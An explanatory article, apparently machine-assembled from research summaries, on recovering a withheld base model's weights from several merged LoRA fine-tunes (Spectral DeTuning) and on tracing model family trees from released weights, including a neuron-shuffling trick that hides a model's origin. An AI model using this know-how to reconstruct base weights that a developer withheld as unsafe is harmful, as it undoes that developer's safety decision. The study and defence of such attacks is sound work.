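# Recovering Base Weights and Model Family Trees from Released Model Weights

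## What do a model's weights keep from the model it was made from?

A neural network is stored as a long list of numbers, called its weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps to improve the network's outputs. A developer who releases an open-weight model publishes the file of weights, usually on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and anyone who downloads it can continue the training. Most released models were made this way. The model used as the starting point is the base model, its exact weights are the base weights, and the resulting model is a fine-tune, or derivative.

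Hosting sites let uploaders name the base of a fine-tune, but many do not. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found this information missing for over 60% of the models on Hugging Face. Every upload does include the weights, however, and researchers have used them to compute the weights of an unavailable base from a group of its fine-tunes, and to work out which models descend from which without relying on what uploaders declare.

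### Weight matrices and two ways to fine-tune them

Most of the arithmetic inside a language model is matrix multiplication. A weight matrix is a rectangular grid of weights. A layer of the network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by the grid and passes the result to the next step. In a model that is 4,096 numbers wide, a typical matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. The whole model has hundreds of weight arrays of various sizes.

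Pre-training starts from random weights and trains them on a very large body of general data. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower data, such as example answers written in the style of an assistant. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, so each new model is as large as the old one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated in *LoRA* that one copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, takes 350 gigabytes, and a hundred fine-tuned copies would take 35 terabytes.

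Their alternative was low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The developer freezes the original matrix W and trains only an addition to it:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product has the same shape as W. The developer picks r, which is usually small. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the product is zero and training begins exactly at the base model. The product is also multiplied by a constant, which one can fold into B.

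For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, B and A hold 65,536 weights each. Together they have 131,072 trainable weights, 1/128 of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues put adapters only on attention matrices (which determine how much each word draws on the others) and froze everything else, so all the other matrices in a model fine-tuned this way are identical to the base model's.

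### Rank, and the singular value decomposition

The product BA has a limited rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1, because the second row is twice the first. A matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, 3) has rank 2, because neither row is a multiple of the other. Every row of BA is a weighted sum of the r rows of A, so an adapter with r = 16 has rank 16 at most, however large the matrix. Hu and colleagues note that ordinary weight matrices typically have full rank, which is 4,096 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

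The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered by size. For the small matrix above it gives:

```
3  2     2.5  2.5      0.5  -0.5
2  3  =  2.5  2.5  +  -0.5   0.5
```

The large piece has size 5 and the small one size 1; these sizes are the singular values. Dropping the small piece leaves the best rank-1 approximation, meaning the rank-1 matrix closest to the original. Similarly, keeping the 16 largest pieces of a big matrix gives its best rank-16 approximation. The SVD also gives a practical way to measure rank. Because rounding errors leave tiny non-zero values, one counts only the singular values above a small threshold.

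### Why one merged matrix does not give up its base

A developer can publish A and B as a separate file for use with the base, or add BA to W and publish only the sum, which is called a merged fine-tune. A merged fine-tune runs as fast as its base, and anyone who has the adapter can recover W by subtracting BA from the merged weights.

Someone who has only W' cannot determine the base. Suppose W' has rows (3, 2) and (2, 3), and the adapter had rank 1. The base could have been (2, 1) and (1, 2), with an adapter of (1, 1) and (1, 1), or it could have been (3, 2) and (1, 1), with an adapter of (0, 0) and (1, 2). Any rank-1 matrix could be the adapter, because subtracting it from W' leaves a possible base. The same holds for a weight matrix from a real model and an adapter of rank 16.

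The rank of W' doesn't help either, because a full-rank base plus a small adapter is usually full rank too. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that even complete post-training (everything done after pre-training) changed the effective rank, a graded version of rank, by only 0.13% in the small model Qwen3-0.6B.

Subtracting one merged fine-tune from another of the same base cancels W and leaves the difference between their adapters. The rank of that difference is at most the sum of the adapters' ranks, so two rank-16 adapters give a rank of at most 32 in a matrix that could have rank 4,096. Two matrices with separate origins would usually leave a difference of full rank. A low-rank difference can therefore show that two models share a base, even to someone who has never seen that base. This pattern depends on the adapter simply being added to the base.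 Yang and colleagues describe DoRA, a variant that rescales each column after adding the adapter, so its change to the base is no longer low in rank.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Full fine-tuning has no such algebraic guarantee, so whether the resulting weights stay close to the base has to be measured. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters with the instruction-following versions their developers made from them. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated, averaged above 0.99 in each of the eight pairs. The size of the change relative to the size of the original weights ranged from 0.6% for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6% for Llama-3.2-1B.

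Nearly every array had still changed. Only two small arrays of the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B were byte-identical, and none of the 291 in Llama-3.1-8B were. A host that compares files by checksum would therefore find no connection between models whose weights are almost the same. The share of individual weights that changes depends partly on the storage format. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of weights changed in variants of Qwen3-14B. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, found that one released training stage of OLMo-2-1B left 48% of the weights unchanged, where rounding to 16 bits had erased the smallest changes.

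Fine-tuning preserves the position of each number in the weights as well as its value, so the high cosines don't come from the shared architecture alone. Wang tested this by shuffling the neurons in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B so that the block still computed the same thing to within rounding error. The block's cosine with its counterpart in the instruction-following version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin from a naive comparison can do the same shuffle.

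How far the weights move depends heavily on the kind of training. In the released models that Shiromani measured, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better, changed the weights by roughly 0.01% to 0.1% of their overall size. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers changed them by about 15%, and a stretch of pre-training by more than a third. However, the two models in Wang's Mistral pair differ by only 0.6%, even though mostly supervised fine-tuning separates them, so the particular recipe seems to matter as much as the type of training. *NormTune* (2026) reports that LoRA and two related methods change the weights substantially less than full fine-tuning does, especially in the early layers.

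Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math are clear exceptions. Both started from the Qwen2.5 base but went through long further pre-training, on code and on mathematics respectively, and Wang found cosines of only about 0.5 to 0.75 between them and their base. Those values are still far above the 0.002 of the shuffled block, but a test with a threshold of 0.99 would wrongly classify both models as unrelated to their base.

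Fine-tuning changes most of the base's weights very little, but the resulting model can still behave quite differently. The size of a weight change also doesn't determine how it affects behaviour. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, adding random noise the same size as Qwen3-0.6B's real post-training update cut accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 59.5% to below 5%, while the real update raised it to 64.5%. In Shiromani's comparison, the DPO updates shifted the models' outputs about 380 to 22,600 times as much as random changes of equal size.

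### Parents, siblings and the model tree

When a developer fine-tunes model P into model C, P is the parent and C is the child. Two children of one parent are siblings. In a model tree, as Horwitz and colleagues define it, the base model is the root and an arrow runs from each parent to each of its children. Every model except the root has exactly one parent. A large collection usually contains several separate trees.

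Suppose a developer makes a chat model and a code model from the same pre-trained model, and two hobbyists then each fine-tune the chat model. The hobbyists' models are siblings, and their last common ancestor, the most recent set of weights from which both descend, is the chat model. The last common ancestor of either one and the code model is the pre-trained model. Someone who has only the two hobbyist models can at best hope to reconstruct the chat model, because nothing in the two files separates the pre-trained weights from what the chat training added to them.

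Some models do not fit on a tree at all. Developers also average or otherwise combine the weights of several models, and the result has more than one parent; Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, exclude such cases for that reason. (This practice is known as merging too, but it is unrelated to merging an adapter into its own base.)

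### Watermarks, fingerprints and tests that run the model

A watermark is a signal that a developer deliberately puts into a model to recognise it later, such as a pattern in the weights or a peculiar response that the model is trained to give to a secret prompt. A weight fingerprint is a quantity that anyone can compute from ordinary weights and that stays similar across a model's descendants, so it works even if the developer did nothing to make the model identifiable. However, a fingerprint supports a weaker conclusion. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a watermark can be checked against a secret key, whereas a fingerprint supports only a judgement of similarity, which is generally probabilistic.

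The literature uses "fingerprinting" and "watermarking" inconsistently. Liu and colleagues found the same mechanism, a secret prompt with a trained response, called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, use "fingerprinting" for both kinds of method and call the embedded kind "invasive".

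A behavioural test runs the model and studies its output instead of reading its weights. Ogawa and colleagues built one that measures the probability each model assigns to a set of training examples. Fine-tuning on the examples raises that probability, and later descendants inherit the rise, which shows which model descends from which. On 25 small trees, the method picked the right parent 74% of the time when the examiners had the actual training examples, compared with about 17% by chance in the seven-model trees. The examiners also had to know the root and the full list of tasks.

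When a model is available only through an online service, a behavioural test is the only option. When the weights are available, they have generally been better evidence. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites comparisons in which tests on outputs alone were less reliable, because outputs vary more than weights do. This advantage may not hold for every kind of model. In experiments reported in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), full-access methods developed for text models did markedly worse on models that also take in images.

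### Two problems with opposite unknowns

Base-weight recovery and lineage inference start from similar files, but what one of them assumes is what the other has to find out.

| | Base-weight recovery | Lineage inference |
|---|---|---|
| At hand | Several fine-tunes | All the models in question |
| Missing | The base weights | The relations between the models |
| Assumed | The fine-tunes share one base | No particular relation |
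| Answer | A set of weight matrices | A verdict on a pair of models, or a model tree |

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, define the recovery problem and propose a method for it, Spectral DeTuning. Given several merged LoRA fine-tunes, without their adapters, the task is to produce matrices whose total distance from the true base weights is below a small tolerance. They treat recovery as an attack because a developer may have withheld the base model as unsafe. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen define the lineage problem as sorting a collection of models into separate trees, then determining which model in each tree was derived from which.

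Recovering base weights and inferring lineage are tractable only because fine-tuning leaves most of the base model in place. Recovery extracts what all the fine-tunes have in common, while lineage inference uses how much two models have in common as evidence that they are related. Recovery assumes that the fine-tunes share a base, so with files of uncertain origin, one would have to establish their lineage before trusting any base weights computed from them.

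## How can several fine-tunes reveal the weights they started from?

Spectral DeTuning (Horwitz et al., ICML 2024) takes several merged fine-tunes and searches for one matrix that differs from each of them by only a low-rank change. A single fine-tune is consistent with many candidate bases, and each additional one rules out most of them.

### What the method needs and what it looks for

The method takes only n merged fine-tunes as input, without their adapters. It uses no training data and never runs the models. It assumes that the fine-tunes share a base and that every developer used LoRA. Merging a second adapter on top of a first doesn't break the LoRA assumption, because the combined change still has a low rank (at most 96 for adapters of rank 32 and 64).

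The method handles each weight matrix separately. A matrix that is identical in all n files has no adapter, so one can copy it. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B language models with adapters on four kinds of attention matrix, which left 128 matrices to recover.

For one such matrix, call the n released versions W'₁ to W'ₙ. Each is the sum of the base W and an unknown change Mᵢ, the product BA of that model's adapter. The method looks for a W and a set of changes that make the following total as small as possible, where every Mᵢ has rank at most r:

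‖W'₁ − (W + M₁)‖² + … + ‖W'ₙ − (W + Mₙ)‖²

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. This sum is the loss, and it is zero, apart from rounding, at the true base and the true adapters. The limit on rank is needed because without it any matrix W would fit, with whatever was left over counted as the adapter.

Spectral DeTuning alternates between finding the best changes for a given W and finding the best W for given changes. Each of these problems is easy, but no simple formula gives W and the changes together.

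### The start and the two steps

The first estimate of W is the plain average of the fine-tunes. This equals the true base plus the average of the adapters, so it is right only if the adapters average to zero. *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models* (Block, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same kind of decomposition to find a starting model that adapts easily to new tasks. It shows that when the adapters' directions are independent, the rank of the average's error is the sum of the adapters' ranks. Five adapters of rank 16 therefore leave an error of rank 80. Averaging more fine-tunes usually makes the error smaller, but it also spreads the error over more directions.

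The SVD step improves the adapter estimates while holding the current estimate of W fixed. It subtracts that estimate from each fine-tune, which leaves a rough version of that model's adapter mixed with remnants of the others. It then takes the singular value decomposition of the difference and keeps only the r largest components. The result is the best rank-r approximation, so no other permitted choice of Mᵢ would fit better at that W.

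The averaging step subtracts each estimated adapter from its own fine-tune, which gives n estimates of the base weights W, and averages them. This average is the best possible W for those adapters. The method then goes back to the SVD step.

Neither step can increase the loss, but the loss may not reach zero, because the procedure can stall at a point that neither step improves. Horwitz and colleagues wrote the procedure in eight lines of Python and ran it for 1,000 rounds on Mistral and a few hundred on smaller image models. Each matrix can be recovered separately, so many machines can share the work. A cluster of desktop graphics cards recovered Mistral-7B in under five minutes.

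### A worked example with three fine-tunes

The following example is invented and doesn't come from the paper. The base W is any 3 by 3 matrix, and diag(3, 0, 0) means a matrix with 3, 0 and 0 along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Three developers each add a rank-1 adapter:

```
W'₁ = W + diag(3, 0, 0)
W'₂ = W + diag(0, 3, 0)
W'₃ = W + diag(0, 0, 3)
```

The average is W + diag(1, 1, 1), so the first estimate is wrong by 1 in each diagonal entry. For the SVD step, subtract this estimate from each fine-tune and keep the largest piece:

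```
model 1:  diag( 2, -1, -1)   keep diag(2, 0, 0)
model 2:  diag(-1,  2, -1)   keep diag(0, 2, 0)
model 3:  diag(-1, -1,  2)   keep diag(0, 0, 2)
```

Each estimated adapter is too small, with a 2 where the true adapter has a 3, but it's in the right place. For the averaging step, subtract each estimated adapter from its fine-tune:

```
model 1:  W + diag(1, 0, 0)
model 2:  W + diag(0, 1, 0)
model 3:  W + diag(0, 0, 1)

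average:  W + diag(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)
```

One round has cut the error from 1 to 1/3. In the first diagonal entry, the estimate from model 1 is still wrong by 1, but the estimates from models 2 and 3 are now correct, so the average is wrong by only 1/3. In the next round, the SVD step keeps 8/3 in place of 2, and the error falls to 1/9. Each further round divides the error by three, so after ten rounds it is 1/59,049.

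### Raising the rank gradually

Real adapters have a much higher rank than 1, which makes the early SVD steps harder. With five fine-tunes of rank 32, the difference between one model and the average combines all five adapters and can have a rank of 160. The SVD step keeps only 32 components of this difference, while the estimate of the base is still poor. Horwitz and colleagues found that high ranks could make convergence slow and inaccurate.

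The method also uses a rank scheduler, which starts by keeping only the largest piece of each difference. Whenever the loss hasn't improved for 15 rounds, the scheduler doubles the number of pieces, so for adapters of rank 64 it moves through 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. If it hasn't reached the full rank halfway through the run, it jumps there. The scheduler is meant to settle the most significant directions before fitting the small ones. When the fine-tunes have adapters of different ranks, each model gets its own scheduler.

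On the image generator Stable Diffusion, more than 95% of the matrices reached a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or less with the scheduler, compared with fewer than 40% without it. The scheduler also reduced the number of rounds needed and made the results vary less from one matrix to another.

### Why two fine-tunes can be too few

Suppose the base is a 2 by 2 matrix W and there are only two fine-tunes, W + diag(3, 0) and W + diag(0, 3). Each differs from W by a rank-1 change. Each also differs from W + diag(3, 3) by a rank-1 change, diag(0, -3) for the first and diag(-3, 0) for the second. The loss is therefore zero for both candidates, and the two fine-tunes alone cannot show which one is the true base.

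Besides these two, infinitely many other candidates fit perfectly. One is W plus the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (-2, 1). The first model's change then has rows (2, -1) and (2, -1), and the second model's has rows (-1, -1) and (2, 2), so both changes have rank 1.

The average of the two fine-tunes is W + diag(1.5, 1.5), halfway between W and W + diag(3, 3). Subtracting it from the first fine-tune leaves diag(1.5, -1.5), whose two pieces are equally large, so the SVD step's choice between them is arbitrary. The estimate moves towards W if the software keeps the positive piece for both models, and towards W + diag(3, 3) if it keeps the negative piece for both.

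The problem arises for any two adapters M₁ and M₂ of rank r, not just for small or diagonal matrices. The matrix W + M₁ + M₂ is a false base that fits perfectly, because subtracting it from the first fine-tune leaves −M₂ and subtracting it from the second leaves −M₁, which both have rank r.

Two fine-tunes may not be enough to recover the base weights, even though they supply more numbers than there are unknowns. Two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices contain about 33.6 million numbers, whereas a base and two rank-16 adapters have only about 17.0 million unknowns. But most of those numbers only reflect the two models' agreement outside the adapters' directions, so they don't determine how to divide the remaining difference between the two adapters.

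Restricting the adapters does not always remove the ambiguity. Block and colleagues allow only symmetric adapters of the form UUᵀ (a thin matrix times its own transpose), which rules out negative changes such as diag(0, -3) that W + diag(3, 3) requires. Even with this restriction, they construct a 2 by 2 example with two tasks and infinitely many solutions, which lie along a hyperbola.

Block and colleagues show that when a wrong answer fits perfectly, its difference from the base has rank at most 2r. For r = 16, that limits the error to at most 32 of 4,096 possible directions. The error can still be large in those directions, as it is in W + diag(3, 3).

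### How a third direction settles the matter

In the 3 by 3 example, the third fine-tune leaves only one possible base. The false base W + diag(3, 3, 0) would still fit the first two models, but the third model's change would then be diag(-3, -3, 3), which has rank 3.

To see that every other false base fails too, suppose the proposed base is W + C, where C is the error. The three implied adapters are M₁ − C, M₂ − C and M₃ − C, and each must have rank at most 1. Subtracting the second from the first cancels C and leaves diag(3, -3, 0), which has rank 2 and is zero outside the first two rows and columns. Two rank-1 matrices can have a rank-2 difference only if both are zero wherever the difference has a zero row or column. C must therefore also be zero outside the first two rows and columns.

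By the same reasoning, models 1 and 3 confine C to the first and third rows and columns, and models 2 and 3 confine it to the second and third. No row belongs to all three pairs, so C must be zero, and W is the only base that fits.

The same approach works for adapters of any rank, as long as the three adapters occupy independent directions. Block and colleagues prove that, for their symmetric adapters, only the true shared matrix gives a perfect fit when there are three or more tasks, whatever the adapters' rank. They found this surprising because earlier theory on learning from several tasks typically required more tasks as the rank grew. A LoRA product BA usually isn't symmetric, but the argument from overlapping rows and columns doesn't depend on symmetry.

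### Why real matrices may need more than three

Horwitz and colleagues used five fine-tunes for Stable Diffusion and eight or twelve for Mistral, depending on the type of fine-tuning, although by this reasoning three should be enough for a large model too. The argument depends on the adapters being independent and the search finding the best fit, and either assumption can fail.

Developers who train on similar data may well change the weights in similar directions. In the extreme case, every adapter contains the same piece S, perhaps because every model learned the same chat format. Then W + S, with S removed from each adapter, fits the fine-tunes as well as W does. More fine-tunes won't help distinguish W from W + S if their adapters all contain S.

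Partial overlap is less damaging, but it can still leave the base undetermined. Suppose we have a third fine-tune, W + diag(0, 5), alongside W + diag(3, 0) and W + diag(0, 3). Its adapter points in the same direction as the second one's. The third model rules out W + diag(3, 3) as the base, but adding any number to the top right entry of W still gives a possible base from which all three models differ by rank-1 changes.

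*Triple Component Matrix Factorization* (2024) studies a related problem in which each observed matrix also contains noise. It proves that exact separation is possible when there is "little overlap" among the shared part, the individual parts and the noise. Released weights also contain a little noise, because saving a merged model rounds every entry.

The twelve Mistral models trained on example answers could easily have overlapped, because each used a random 80% of the same dataset, so any two shared at least 60% of it. But their adapters also had rank 64, compared with 32 for Stable Diffusion, so the higher number of fine-tunes may have more than one cause.

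The search can also run into trouble when one adapter is much larger than the others. Suppose that the first adapter in the 3 by 3 example is diag(9, 0, 0) and the other two stay as they were. The average is now W + diag(3, 1, 1). Subtracting it from the second fine-tune leaves diag(-3, 2, -1), and the largest piece is the -3, which is a remnant of the first model's adapter. The SVD step keeps this piece and discards the 2 that belongs to the second model. The third model goes wrong in the same way, and the averaging step returns W + diag(3, 1, 1) again. The procedure has made no progress, although W is still the only base that fits. (Rounding errors may eventually dislodge it.)

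Two more fine-tunes fix this. If the matrices are 5 by 5 and the new models have a 3 in the fourth and fifth diagonal entries, respectively, the large adapter contributes only 9/5 = 1.8 to the average. Subtracting the average from the second fine-tune leaves -1.8 in the first entry and 2.4 in the second, so the SVD step correctly picks the second entry. From then on, every round divides the error by five. The extra models weren't needed to determine the base, but they gave the search a better starting point.

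Block and colleagues similarly found that a search may miss the right answer even when that answer is unique. They prove that with two tasks, a suitable local search always reaches a perfect fit, but this fit may be wrong. With three or more tasks, any perfect fit is right, but there can be false minima, points where the loss is above zero and every small change increases it. They found such points when they deliberately searched for them, but almost never came across them in ordinary experiments.

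Someone using Spectral DeTuning can see the loss but not how far the estimate is from the true base. Horwitz and colleagues tracked both over 200 rounds on Stable Diffusion and found a correlation of 0.994 on logarithmic scales. A loss that stays well above zero is therefore a useful warning that the search has stalled. A loss near zero is reassuring only if there are enough independent fine-tunes, because a wrong base can fit two models perfectly.

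### Estimating the adapters' ranks

The method also requires r, which a developer who publishes only merged weights may not disclose. Guessing too high brings back false solutions. If we assumed rank 2 in the original 3 by 3 example, W + diag(3, 3, 3) would fit all three models, with changes such as diag(0, -3, -3). At rank 3, every matrix would fit and the method would stop at the plain average. If the guess is too low, the estimated adapters can't fully match the real ones, so the true base no longer gives a loss of zero.

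Horwitz and colleagues estimate the adapters' ranks from the differences between pairs of fine-tunes, since the rank of each difference is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks, rᵢ + rⱼ. To measure the rank of a difference, they sort its singular values from largest to smallest and look for a large drop, measured as a ratio, between one value and the next. The values before the drop come from the adapters, and those after it are mostly noise.

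Suppose that three fine-tunes give differences of rank 40, 72 and 96. The unknown ranks then have to satisfy:

```
r₁ + r₂ ≥ 40
r₁ + r₃ ≥ 72
r₂ + r₃ ≥ 96
```

Many sets of ranks meet these conditions, so the method chooses the one with the smallest total, with every rank at least 1. Minimising a sum under conditions like these is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves quickly. This example can also be solved by hand. Adding the three conditions shows that twice the total is at least 208, so the total is at least 104. It can equal 104 only if all three conditions hold with equality. Adding the first two and subtracting the third then gives 2r₁ = 16, so r₁ = 8. The first two conditions then give r₂ = 32 and r₃ = 64.

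Two fine-tunes aren't enough to determine the rank of each one's update either. If their difference has rank 40, the updates could have ranks 8 and 32, or 20 and 20. Six fine-tunes give 15 pairwise differences from which to estimate six ranks, so the estimate has considerable redundancy.

The conditions are inequalities because when two adapters share a direction, the rank of their difference can be lower than the sum of their ranks. If the first two adapters above shared one direction, their difference might have rank 39 instead of 40. Minimizing the total rank would then give ranks of 7.5, 31.5 and 64.5. Since ranks must be whole numbers, fractions would suggest an overlap or a measurement error. But Horwitz and colleagues recovered the correct ranks every time in tests on hundreds of combinations of LoRAs with different ranks.

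The matrix also has to be large enough. If two adapters' ranks add up to more than the matrix's smaller dimension, the rank of the difference can't reach their sum, and the condition doesn't constrain either adapter enough. This is rarely a problem with ranks of 8 to 64 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

### Finding a model with a different base

The same subtractions can reveal a model that doesn't belong in the group, because its difference from the others will usually have full rank. Horwitz and colleagues tested this by adding a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a group based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two versions have the same architecture, so their weights have matching shapes. The added model had a full-rank difference from every other model, while the differences within the original group had low rank. Anyone trying to recover the base could therefore find and remove such a model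 first.

If a collection contained several models fine-tuned from each of two bases, one could group the models whose weights differ by low-rank matrices, then run the recovery on each group separately. Methods for rebuilding family trees similarly use the rank of the difference between two models' weights as a distance between them.

If the difference between two models' weights has full rank, the models aren't both low-rank fine-tunes of the same weights. They may still share a base, because the difference between a full fine-tune and a LoRA fine-tune of the same base may also have full rank. The full fine-tune is unsuitable for Spectral DeTuning, even though it descends from the base being recovered.

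## How well has base-weight recovery worked, and when does it fail?

In tests by Horwitz and colleagues, Spectral DeTuning recovered the base weights of an image classifier, an image generator and a 7-billion-parameter language model almost exactly. The tests required models with public bases, because measuring the error requires the true weights. The test files were cleaner than most released models, mainly because they had not been rounded to 16 bits.

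### The benchmark

*LoWRA Bench* (2024), named after "LoRA Weight Recovery Attack", is a benchmark for base-weight recovery. It has four sets of 15 LoRA fine-tunes. One set starts from ViT (a vision transformer that classifies photographs), one from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and two from Mistral-7B-v0.1. An attack has to recover 24 matrices for ViT, 264 for Stable Diffusion and 128 for each Mistral set.

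Horwitz and colleagues trained the ViT adapters themselves at rank 16, each on a different image dataset. They also trained both Mistral sets at rank 64, one on example answers and the other with DPO. Within each Mistral set, the models differ only in their random seed and their sample of the data.

The Stable Diffusion adapters, which have rank 32, come from civitai, a public marketplace for image models, so the researchers describe this as a test "in the wild". However, all 15 adapters are by a single civitai user, according to the *LoWRA Bench* dataset card. That user probably reused the same settings, so the set may be more uniform than a random sample from the marketplace.

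The researchers ran each experiment ten times, each time on a new random subset of the 15 fine-tunes. They compared the recovered weights with those of a single fine-tune and with the plain average of the subset's weights, which is also where Spectral DeTuning starts.

### How the benchmark measures error

The main measure, W-Error, is computed by taking the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared difference between the recovered and true weights in each matrix, then averaging these logarithms over all matrices. A W-Error of -16 corresponds to a typical error of 10⁻⁸ per weight, and -18 to 10⁻⁹.

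The logarithm stops a few bad matrices from dominating the score. If nine matrices have a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸ and the tenth has an error of 10⁻⁸, the plain average is 10⁻⁹, which doesn't show that nine were recovered far more accurately. The W-Error is -17, which is so close to the -18 for the nine successes that the failure is easy to miss.

In a Stable Diffusion run that Horwitz and colleagues show in detail, Spectral DeTuning reached a W-Error of -17.6, compared with -7.4 for the plain average of the models, an improvement of about ten orders of magnitude. Without the logarithm, the mean squared error fell by a factor of only 45, because a few matrices had not converged. The formal definition of recovery sums the distances over all matrices, so the result under that definition would depend mainly on those few.

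Even so, the images from that run were almost the same as the base model's. Over 200 rounds of another Stable Diffusion run, W-Error had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the images, so it seems to be a fair guide to how the recovered model behaves.

### Results

Lower values in this table are better.

| Base model | Fine-tunes used | W-Error, one fine-tune | W-Error, plain average | W-Error, Spectral DeTuning |
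|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | -4.6 | -5.2 | -15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | -6.9 | -7.5 | -17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, example answers | 12 | -8.7 | -9.3 | -16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 8 | -9.9 | -10.8 | -22.1 |

Spectral DeTuning improved on the plain average by a factor of 10⁷ to 10¹¹. The DPO result has a typical error of about 10⁻¹¹ per weight, which is roughly as exact as the 32-bit format allows, since neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.001 are about 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The other three results are less precise and vary by a factor of about 100 between runs.

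Horwitz and colleagues also compared each model's internal activations or generated images with those of the base model. For ViT, they measured the cosine distance between activations on 5,000 photographs. It was about 0.1 for a single fine-tune, 0.05 for the plain average and one millionth for the recovered weights. For Stable Diffusion, they generated images from 100 captions and measured how different they looked using LPIPS, which is 0 for identical images. A single fine-tune scored 0.514, the plain average 0.482 and the recovered model 0.009.

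For Mistral, the researchers ran 100 prompts with a fixed random seed, so that two nearly identical models should choose the same words. They scored the answers by the logarithm of the distance between text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Lower scores mean more similar answers. In the set trained on example answers, the scores were -1.0 for a single fine-tune, -1.0 for the plain average and -9.3 for the recovered model. In the DPO set, they were -3.1, -3.5 and -14.7, respectively.

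The recovered score for the example-answer set had a standard deviation of 6.9, nearly as large as the score. Presumably some runs reproduced the base model's text almost word for word and others did not.

### Mixed ranks, higher ranks and run time

Adapters from different developers will often have different ranks. Horwitz and colleagues tested recovery in this case with six civitai adapters for Stable Diffusion, of ranks 8, 32, 32, 32, 64 and 100. Their method's W-Error was -14.5 and its image distance was 0.073, compared with -7.0 and 0.307 for the plain average. They call this a minor decrease in performance, although the image distance is about eight times the 0.009 from the main experiment.

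Recovery can fail when the adapters have a high rank. In an appendix, the researchers recovered ViT from adapters of four different ranks. They report two sets of results with different values, but label both as using five models, so one label may be wrong. In both sets, the W-Error stays below -15 for ranks 8 and 12. At rank 32, it is -4.8 in one set and -9.6 in the other. A W-Error of -4.8 is hardly better than using a single fine-tune.

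Five adapters of rank 32 span at most 160 independent directions in matrices 768 wide, so if the adapters are independent, the true base should still be the only perfect fit. The search probably got stuck before finding it. Recovery did not have this problem on Stable Diffusion, which also had five adapters of rank 32, so the rank and number of models alone are not enough to predict success.

Even with the rank scheduler, 1.9% of the Stable Diffusion matrices, or about five of the 264, did not reach an error of 10⁻¹⁶.

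The run time of under five minutes for Mistral-7B depends on having many machines. In the instructions for their code, Horwitz and colleagues report that a single matrix takes under five minutes on one desktop graphics card, an RTX2080. With 128 matrices to recover, one card might take up to eleven hours, which is still little computation compared with training such a model.

### What the DPO models started from

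Horwitz and colleagues trained 15 models on example answers, then trained each one further with DPO. Each final model should therefore differ from Mistral-7B-v0.1 by the changes from both stages, which could have a combined rank of 128. However, the benchmark seems to include only the DPO change.

The DPO models in *LoWRA Bench* were probably trained directly from Mistral-7B-v0.1, without first being trained on example answers. The merging code on the dataset card adds one rank-64 adapter directly to the Mistral-7B-v0.1 weights. The measured distances also suggest this, since a single DPO model is about 17 times closer to the base by mean squared error than a single model trained on example answers. A model that had been through both stages should be at least about as far from the base as one that had been through only the first, unless DPO happened to undo the earlier training. The text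 scores fit this explanation too, since single DPO models wrote answers closer to the base's.

If this inference is right, the recovery targeted the original pre-trained weights, but its eight inputs weren't finished chat models. Each was the pre-trained model plus a DPO change, without the training on example answers that was meant to come before DPO. The W-Error of -22.1, the best in the benchmark, would then come from weight changes with half the rank of those in finished models. The set trained on example answers doesn't have this complication, so its -16.5 is better evidence of how well the method works on a language model.

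### How many models are enough

Horwitz and colleagues varied the number of fine-tunes from 2 to 15. The DPO set reached the lowest W-Error of the four sets, but the recovered model's text matched the base model's only once they used eight fine-tunes. DPO changed the weights so little that a single fine-tune scores -9.9 without any recovery, which makes a low W-Error easier to reach in that set. W-Error values are therefore not comparable between models.

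Both Mistral sets have rank 64, so rank cannot explain why the researchers used twelve models for one and eight for the other. The plain averages suggest that the reason may be how closely related the adapters in each set are. If they were unrelated, averaging n models would divide the squared error by n. Averaging the eight DPO models divided it by 7.1, while averaging the twelve models trained on example answers divided it by only 4.2.

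As a rough model, suppose that each adapter consists of a part that all of them have in common and a part of its own. The common part would then make up about 17% of the squared size of the change in the example-answer set, about 5% in the two image sets and 2% in the DPO set. Greater overlap in the example-answer set is therefore a likely reason why recovery needed more models. (This is a calculation from the published averages, and Horwitz and colleagues don't make it.)

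### A change that all the models share

Moderate overlap of this kind evidently did not prevent recovery. Recovery fails when every adapter contains exactly the same low-rank component S, because W + S then fits the fine-tunes as well as the base W does.
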